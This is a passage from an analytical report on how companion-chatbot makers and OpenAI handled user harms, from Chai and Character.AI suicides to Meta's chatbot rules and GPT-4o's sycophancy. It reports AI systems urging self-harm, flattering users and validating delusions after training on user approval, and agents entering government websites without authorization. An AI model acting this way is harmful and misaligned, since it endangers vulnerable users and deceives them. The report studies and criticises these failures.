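There is no record of anyone warning Chai before the death, and the company acted quickly once it learned of it. William Beauchamp, a co-founder, told Vice that staff had "worked around the clock" on a safeguard as soon as they heard. He said the app would now show helpful text beneath the conversation when a user raised something unsafe, as Twitter and Instagram did. Beauchamp sent the reporters a picture of a character answering a question about suicide with a hotline.

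*Vice* then tested the app, and the chatbot still provided very harmful information when a reporter explicitly asked for help to die. *De Standaard* also tested it by creating a character and posing as a depressed person. The character tried a few times to cheer the reporter up, then urged suicide moments later. It isn't clear whether *De Standaard* ran its test before or after Chai added the safeguard.

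Vice's result is more telling because an explicit request for help to die, made in a single message, should be easy for a safeguard to catch. If the safeguard could not handle that, it probably would not have helped Pierre, whose conversations moved toward suicide through talk of climate change and sacrifice. However, Chai had built the feature Vice tested in a hurry, and neither newsroom's test is evidence about the models Chai runs in 2026.

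Chai also had a business reason to prefer adding a message beneath the conversation to changing the character. The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame the openly available model Chai had started from, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Beauchamp said the result was a model that users can love, and that some had asked to marry it.

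### Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and cartoon figures, and some that present themselves as psychologists or doctors. In 2026, state attorneys general cited a figure of more than 20 million monthly users for its maker, Character Technologies.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. The attorneys general have since alleged that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing it posed serious risks. If so, the company knew of the danger before the lawsuit, but October 2024 is the earliest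 firm date for when the danger was publicly known.

Around the time of the suit, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Over the following months it added a separate model for under-18s and activity reports for parents. These corrections were partial, because teenagers could still talk to the characters for as long as they liked.

Meanwhile, the company tried to have Garcia's lawsuit dismissed, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims. According to her written testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025), she filed her amended complaint on November 9, 2024, and the company moved to dismiss it on January 24, 2025. If the argument had succeeded, families would have had little hope of suing over anything a chatbot told its users, and companies would have lost one of their main reasons to address the harms.

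Judge Anne Conway rejected it on May 21, 2025. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists product liability and wrongful death among the claims at stake. The ruling was narrower than that title suggests, because Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage". She also found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", FOX 10 Phoenix reported. Garcia's claims against Google went ahead too.

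FIRE, an American free-speech organization, called the judge's analysis cursory and argued that courts had for decades rejected similar claims against other media. A company that loses a motion like this has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, so the question stayed with the trial court.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the decision to litigation and regulatory pressure. By then, that pressure included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the first state laws on companion chatbots. The announcement came about 12 months after Garcia sued and 20 months after her son's death.

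Garcia and all the defendants then agreed to settle, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The five cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and no higher court reviewed the ruling on speech.

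The best evidence that harmful conversations continued after the lawsuit made the problem public comes from another suit against the company, filed by Kentucky's attorney general. A less redacted version of that complaint became public in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reported that it describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users, some of them allegedly children, to starve or hurt themselves.

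The conversations alleged in the pending case took place in 2025, after Garcia's suit and the company's first safety features. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behavior in the app in October 2026 and could not. The company had added more protections by then, so this is a small sign of progress, though one reporter's test of an app with millions of users is weak evidence either way.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the court that any sale of the business or its data would have to address what they called "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states were reserving their right to object later, not suing or formally objecting to a sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI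 Bankruptcy* (2026) says the states are concerned that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Those limits were the strongest correction in any of these companion apps, and two years after the lawsuit, whether they lasted depended on whoever might buy the company.

### Meta's chatbot characters

US senator Edward Markey warned Meta about its AI chatbots before any scandal. On September 27, 2023, he wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking the company to keep minors away from the chatbots. He also asked whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users. Meta's reply on October 25, 2023, confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations but, by Markey's account, ignored the question about research. Markey describes the exchange in a second letter (Markey, 2025).

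New Mexico sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained internal messages that became public on January 26, 2026. Reuters reported that the state alleges Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions even though Meta's own safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg thought companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, though he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexualized conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and provoke a backlash. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for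 parental controls" but met resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, so they are other people's accounts of what he thought. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that the documents show Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit conversations away from younger users. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because Zuckerberg may have opposed both explicit conversations with minors and the parental controls that some staff wanted.

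Before Reuters published details of Meta's internal chatbot rules on August 14, 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Global News carries the Reuters report in *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. They allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

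Meta's written rules allowed the behavior, whereas Replika, Chai and Character.AI could plausibly say that a model had done something they did not want. Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which he said prohibited sexual roleplay between adults and minors, and he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If the passages were a mistake, several departments had passed a long document without anyone removing them.

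Meta deleted the passages that month, after Reuters asked about them. It then promised to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes. Markey wrote on September 8 to repeat his 2023 request that Meta keep minors away from the chatbots altogether.

On October 17, 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, starting early the next year. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) also said that teenagers already had access to only a limited set of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and that Meta had designed the characters to steer away from self-harm and suicide. If these protections worked as described, Meta had corrected a good part of the problem within about two months of the Reuters report, but the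 description comes from executives who were responsible for the products.

Meta took the larger step on January 23, 2026, when it said it would stop teenagers everywhere from using its existing AI characters, starting in the coming weeks. The block would cover anyone who had given a teenager's birthday or whom Meta's software flagged as probably being a teenager. Meta called this a temporary pause while it built a new version of the characters. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a report that Ammon News reposted, that the company didn't want to build the parental controls twice.

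That may be true, but Meta had other reasons to act then. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the company was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harms to children. The New Mexico documents became public three days after the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these influenced the decision.

As of July 2026, Meta's account of the pause gave no date for the characters' return. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the general assistant, and Meta added protections to it during the year. In July it introduced alerts for parents whose children talk to the assistant about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, 2026). In October it extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their teenager has asked about over the past seven days but not the conversations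 (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

A parent might not learn much from a list of topics. Judging from Moore and colleagues' logs, the harm seems to lie largely in how the chatbot responds, and a parent who sees only "physics" or "relationships" can't tell whether the assistant is helping with homework or encouraging a delusion.

### How long correction took

The table gives one correction lag for each product, counted from a date when the company certainly had notice of the problem or when the press made it public.

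| Product | Start | Remedy | Lag | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2, 2023: the Garante orders a block over missing age checks and other violations | Age check still deficient on April 10, 2025 | Over 26 months, without a full remedy | Weak age checks |
| Chai | Late March 2023: *La Libre* reports a death | Crisis message added soon afterwards | Probably days | Harmful replies to explicit requests |
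| Character.AI | October 2024: Garcia sues | October 29, 2025: the company announces an end to minors' open-ended chats | About 12 months | Adults' chats, and possible gaps in the limits on minors |
| Meta's AI characters | August 14, 2025: Reuters reports the internal rules | January 23, 2026: the company announces a pause for teenagers | Just over 5 months | Adults' access, and teenagers' access to the assistant |

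Meta's lag depends more on the starting date than the other companies' lags do. It is almost 28 months from Markey's first letter and nearly two years from the alleged internal warnings of early 2024. Starting with the letter seems a bit unfair to Meta, since Markey was predicting harm in 2023 and had little evidence of it yet. The internal warnings would be a fairer starting point if a court confirms them.

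The quickest remedies were also the weakest. Chai added its crisis message almost at once, and Meta deleted the offending passages within weeks, but neither step stopped anyone from using the product. Character.AI and Meta took months or years to block any users. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a company can add a crisis message at little expense but loses users when it excludes minors. Judging the companies by how fast they "responded" would make all of them look better than they should.

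The reasons for the delay differ by case. At Character.AI and Meta, harm continued mostly because the same service stayed open to the same people. Each company eventually closed it to minors without waiting for a technical breakthrough, and Meta expected the change to take only weeks. This is good evidence that a remedy was available earlier, and it fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that companies tried and failed.

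Chai fits their claim better, because it tried, apparently in earnest, to fix the behavior, which still continued. Character.AI may also fit, if the conversations Kentucky describes got past the features the company had already added. Replika is harder to place, because a software company should be able to check ages, yet Luka's system was still failing the regulator's tests two years later.

A defender of the companies could reply that a remedy is obvious only in hindsight. In late 2024 Character.AI had millions of users and faced an allegation about one death, which it disputed. A company can't reasonably be expected to withdraw a product every time someone sues. Replika's experience also shows that taking a companion away can hurt the people who rely on it most.

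This is a fair objection to permanent withdrawal, but a weaker one to a temporary restriction. Meta described its own measure as a pause until something better was ready. Character.AI could have done the same for minors while it investigated, and lifted the pause if the allegations proved unfounded. It would have lost some revenue and upset some teenagers, but that seems reasonable given a credible report of a child's death.

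### Whether lessons passed from one company to the next

By the time Setzer died, anyone in the industry could have read about users who had become dependent on Replika, the Italian authority's objection to missing age checks, and Pierre's death. Character.AI still let minors talk to its characters without limit for another 20 months. These earlier cases don't seem to have changed what other companies did.

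One reason is that a supplier's refusal to serve a risky product can slow it down only if the product's maker cannot get a model elsewhere. When OpenAI broke with Replika, the app survived the loss of OpenAI's models. Chai started from GPT-J, an openly released model, so no supplier could cut Chai off after Pierre's death.

A company can also forget its own lessons. OpenAI's staff had debated emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, but the company did not begin to study ChatGPT users' emotional attachment until 2024. One of the researchers described that work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness". In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing the position it had taken after Replika.

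The norm that chatbots should not claim to have feelings may also have weakened. Vice reported in 2023 that Chai's character presented itself as an emotional being, which developers had trained ChatGPT and Google's Bard not to do because it is misleading and potentially harmful. Yet claims of sentience were common in the chats that Moore and colleagues studied, most of which were with GPT-4o, a general assistant.

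Meta's pause is the most plausible case of one company following another. It came less than three months after Character.AI announced a similar ban, which Meta would have known about. But Markey had asked Meta for the same thing in 2023, so Meta did not need to get the idea from Character.AI. Both companies were also facing lawsuits over harm to children, so they may simply have responded to the same kind of pressure.

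If so, failures were being corrected, but more because of liability than learning. Companies acted when they were themselves exposed to lawsuits or bad press, and another company's scandal was not enough. However, these four products are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often other companies learned in time. A company that read about Pierre and quietly decided not to launch a companion for teenagers would not have made the news.

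### Taking a product away from a group of users

The Italian block, Character.AI's ban and Meta's pause deserve more credit than the other remedies because each ended, for a whole group of people, the conversations in which the harm occurred. A remedy like this works even if nobody understands why the model misbehaves. It covers dependence, sexual content and bad replies to suicidal users at once, and the company doesn't have to reproduce a conversation thousands of messages long to find out whether a safeguard still holds. Outsiders can also roughly check it by trying to open an account.

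The weak point is identifying which users are minors. Luka said for years that it excluded minors, but in February 2023 it had no way of doing so. Meta relies on the birthday a user enters and on software that guesses which users have lied about their age. It has resisted going further. After New Mexico won a jury trial against Meta under its consumer protection law, the state asked for mandatory age verification, and Meta responded in a court filing that it would have to withdraw from the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The trial concerned more than chatbots, but age verification matters for them too, because a ban on teenagers' use of AI characters works only to the extent that the company can identify teenagers.

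Restrictions on minors also don't protect adults. Of these measures, only the Italian order did. Neither Character.AI's ban nor Meta's pause would have applied to Pierre, who was a married father.

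## When the harmful behavior is profitable: GPT-4o from the April 2025 update to its retirement

The restrictions on companion apps did not help users of ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, most of them adults. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025 and was used in most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied. The role of profit is also easiest to examine in GPT-4o's case, because OpenAI published its own account of what went wrong and dozens of current and former employees talked to reporters.

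### Training on what users like

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used them. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

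GPT-4o did very well on that measure. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traced its popularity to a training method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. According to the article, which Low (2025) reposted, early versions trained heavily this way were hardly any better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, it did far better than the company expected.

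Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. One person who worked on the model said the effect on daily users was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump."

OpenAI was therefore training GPT-4o on users' approval well before April 2025, and undoing a single update could not remove all of the effects.

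### The first warnings, and Adam Raine

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders described extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to know them better than any person did and to reveal cosmic secrets. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this was how the company became aware of the behavior.

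This was an early but weak warning. OpenAI could not tell from enthusiastic emails how many people were in trouble, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking with it about suicide in March 2025. His parents describe months of such conversations, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The chatbot occasionally suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and its last messages gave him practical instructions. He died on April 11, 2025.

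Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, alleging that the company had knowingly put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o. In its answer that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it.

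Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o notorious for flattery, so it cannot have contributed to his death. In his last days, the default version of GPT-4o was probably the one from late March, which OpenAI soon restored as the more balanced one.

### The update called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

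Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes a weaker warning. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some thought the model "felt" slightly off. The employees and the company differ on how clearly the testers named the problem, but agree that OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called that "the wrong call".

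OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

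By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. Some reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. HH's training added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

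A simplified example shows how this could make a model more sycophantic even if nobody touched the older signals. Suppose that training combines one primary signal with the thumbs signal, and that *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal:

total score = (1 − *w*) × primary signal + *w* × thumbs signal

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post gives no real ones.) If the thumbs signal has a weight *w* of 0.2 and the primary signal has the remaining 0.8, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever *w* is above one third, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

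OpenAI thinks something like this happened. It wrote that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the primary signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". These changes included the thumbs signal and changes to how the model handled memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation: the teams investigating HH found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

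OpenAI had no test to show whether the A/B results or its own testers were right. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's written principles discouraged it, but OpenAI did not require anyone to measure it before a release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. More A/B testing would not have helped much, because users' enjoyment of flattery improved the model's results in those tests.

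In its May post OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It has since held back at least one model for its behavior. In September 2026 it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, over concerns about unauthorized actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI failed to make this kind of decision about HH. But when it delayed Astra, the whole industry was under pressure to slow down, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, so the delay may have had little to do with its 2025 promises.

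### What the rollback left in place

On April 28, OpenAI restored a late-March update that staff called GG. After the trouble with HH, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an older version would have lacked its gains in math, science and coding. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima describes the restored model as still sycophantic.

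OpenAI had fixed the version people were mocking but kept a milder one that its chief executive had publicly criticized. GPT-4o stayed the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, through the spring and summer, ChatGPT uncritically agreed with some people who used it for many hours a day, with devastating consequences.

OpenAI worked on the problem in the meantime. In the spring it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and put more people and money into understanding it. In June Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told colleagues about his team's work on protecting vulnerable users, and several came forward with stories about their own relatives and friends. OpenAI says it also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing later models too much.

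Judging by Altman's remark, an older version might have been less sycophantic, but it's less clear that it would have been safe. If Raine's parents are right that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, some of those conversations took place before GG existed.

### Withdrawn, restored and retired

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users were angry because the change disrupted their work. Others felt they had lost a friend. One, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

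Three days later, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work. Roytburg (2025) reported that he soon admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch.

Those three days show that OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from all of ChatGPT's ordinary users at once, and that it had a replacement it considered better. From then on, the company kept the older model available by choice.

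The less agreeable GPT-5 was also a commercial worry. In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, the same alarm OpenAI had used for sycophancy about six months earlier. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

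That month Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Customers could now choose a personality for it, such as candid, quirky or friendly. In a public question-and-answer session in late October, users asked about GPT-4o more than anything else. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now.

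Altman acknowledged the harm and promised continued access on the same occasion, which is the clearest sign that OpenAI knowingly kept the model in use. In his defense, OpenAI was by then sending some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

Altman declared a "code red" over Google's progress in a memo that Goldman (2025) dates to December 1. He told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. User signals were the same kind of training data that had made GPT-4o so popular. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using them, and a spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback against expert review and extensive testing. They may be right, but the incentive to train on users' approval was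 as strong as ever.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) publicly wrote that newer models now offered the warmth and customization that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to people the *Journal* interviewed for the article in To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Lawyers for the families who were suing believed their lawsuits had forced the decision.

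All of these reasons may have played a part. If low use was decisive, OpenAI withdrew a harmful model only once few people would miss it. If harm was decisive, OpenAI already had that reason in October, when Altman himself described the harm.

### After February 2026

Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not end all access to it. OpenAI also sells its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers build them into their own products, and it announced no changes to the API in January 2026. Some devoted users were soon building their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

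One of the several versions of GPT-4o in the API was called chatgpt-4o-latest, which suggests that it was the version ChatGPT used. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public list of retired models, shows that developers lost access to it on February 17, four days after ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o. OpenAI had given developers three months' notice, the usual minimum for a specialized version. Its policy as of 2026 allows less notice when safety requires it.

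The others were fixed copies from May, August and November 2024. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI scheduled the May copy to end on October 23, 2026, the day it switched off a group of older models. The August and November copies are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. All three copies are older than GG and HH, so OpenAI did not leave its most flattering versions on sale for another year. The January shutdown looks routine, because OpenAI announced it together with the end of GPT-4.1 and two smaller models and recommended the same replacement for all of them.

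The warmth that people missed came back to ChatGPT partly as a setting. Users could pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI wrote that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it promised fewer overcautious or preachy replies. It retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after their release, so it was willing to withdraw a model quickly when fewer people were attached to it.

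A warmth setting is better than HH in one respect, because users know they asked for warmth and can turn it down. A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with false beliefs. Still, the people most at risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot are probably among the most likely to turn the warmth up.

OpenAI went further for teenagers on August 18, 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17 and barred it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that the company could switch off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. That claim goes too far, because ChatGPT may stop following such a rule in a very long conversation, and adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to decide for themselves. But Elgan has a point that OpenAI could apply the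 same rule to adults, or at least let them choose it.

OpenAI promised an adult version of ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. It planned the release for December 2025, postponed it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons, based on reporting by the *Financial Times*. Engineers had trouble training the model to produce sexual content without producing illegal scenarios. Advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachment. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

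The company also could not reliably tell who was an adult. Its age check misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date in September 2026.

In this case OpenAI had a financial reason to be cautious. The same week news of the decision broke, it told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. The profit motive can speed up a correction when the harm becomes expensive for the company.

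### Five lags in one case

The length of OpenAI's delay depends on which problem and which remedy one has in mind.

| Problem | Awareness | Remedy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH's extreme flattery | April 27, 2025: OpenAI concludes that the update has gone wrong | April 28, 2025: rollback begins | 1 day |
| Strange conversations with earlier versions | March 2025: users' emails reach OpenAI's leaders | August 7, 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default | Over 4 months |
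| Sycophancy in the restored March version | April 28, 2025: OpenAI restores it | August 7, 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default | 101 days |
| Subscribers' continued access to GPT-4o | August 10, 2025: Altman announces its return | February 13, 2026: OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT | 187 days |
| Developers' access to chatgpt-4o-latest | April 28, 2025: OpenAI restores the March version in ChatGPT | February 17, 2026: OpenAI removes it from the API | 295 days |

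The first lag is very short, and anyone who cites the April rollback as proof that companies fix AI failures quickly is relying on that row alone. The second lag is the least certain, because the emails gave OpenAI a reason to investigate but did not identify the problem. The fourth is the hardest for OpenAI to explain, because the company already had a replacement and had briefly made everyone use it.

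### Whether profit caused the delay

Profit was clearly part of why OpenAI released HH. The company needed more people to use and pay for ChatGPT, it measured how often they came back, and it chose the version that did best. The missing sycophancy test was also a cause, but not a fully separate one, because companies tend to start with the measurements their business needs. OpenAI had been paying to measure usage since 2023, but two years later it still had no routine test for a behavior that its own principles discouraged.

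However, OpenAI gave up HH, its best-performing candidate, within days. A company that cared only about engagement would have kept it, or at least waited to see whether the complaints died down. The flattery was embarrassing, everyone could see it, and OpenAI lost little by going back, none of which was true of the quieter sycophancy that remained.

Technical difficulty explains the delay from April to August better than profit does. OpenAI wanted a model that kept GG's abilities without its sycophancy, and it needed time to build one. Better math and coding also have commercial value, but they are useful to people in a way that sycophancy is not. The company also may not have grasped how serious the harm was, because it had not been looking for distress in users' conversations. Even so, it could have taken some simple steps sooner. Reminders to take breaks required no advance in training,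 but OpenAI introduced them only in August.

Difficulty and ignorance can't explain the period after August 10, because OpenAI had GPT-5 and by October had estimated how many users showed signs of crisis. The best explanation other than profit is care for people who had become attached to GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that taking it away could lead some users to kill themselves. Platformer argued that companies should give people at least several months before shutting off a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Some supporters were still asking for GPT-4o's return in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

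These are good reasons for a gradual withdrawal, but OpenAI's conduct only partly fits them. It restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, although people on free accounts had lost the same companion. It did not say at the time when access would end or set out a plan for helping people move on, and it gave users 15 days' notice when it eventually retired the model.

A more charitable reading is that the paywall was a substantial partial correction, whatever the motive. It cut GPT-4o's audience from hundreds of millions of people to a small group who had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a menu for each new chat.

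Profit probably lengthened the delay after August, but mostly by making OpenAI reluctant to upset its users. Subscription fees from GPT-4o's remaining users were probably a smaller consideration. If 300,000 people, roughly the *Journal*'s estimate of how many still used the model, were each paying $20 a month, they would have brought in $6 million a month. That was little for a company valued at $500 billion that had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centers and chips. OpenAI had more to fear from another public revolt while it was trying to raise daily use and hold off Google.

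It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for profit or out of concern for its users, because the training that raised ChatGPT's daily use also helped create the attachment that later became a reason for keeping the model. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, users would have had less time to grow dependent on it, and concern for them would have been a weaker reason for delay.

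## When the harm is diffuse: counting rare crises among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI learned about HH's flattery within days because ordinary users could see it in almost any conversation and complained publicly. The crises in the lawsuits were far less visible because each one developed in a single person's private chats, and together they were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT use.

An air crash is easy to notice because it happens in one place on one day, everyone knows whose aircraft it was, and nobody needs statistics to tell that something went wrong. Harm spread thinly over many people lacks these signs. If a fault in a fleet of aircraft instead caused one passenger in every 1,400 to have a breakdown some weeks after landing, each affected passenger's doctor would see one puzzling patient, and the airline might notice nothing.

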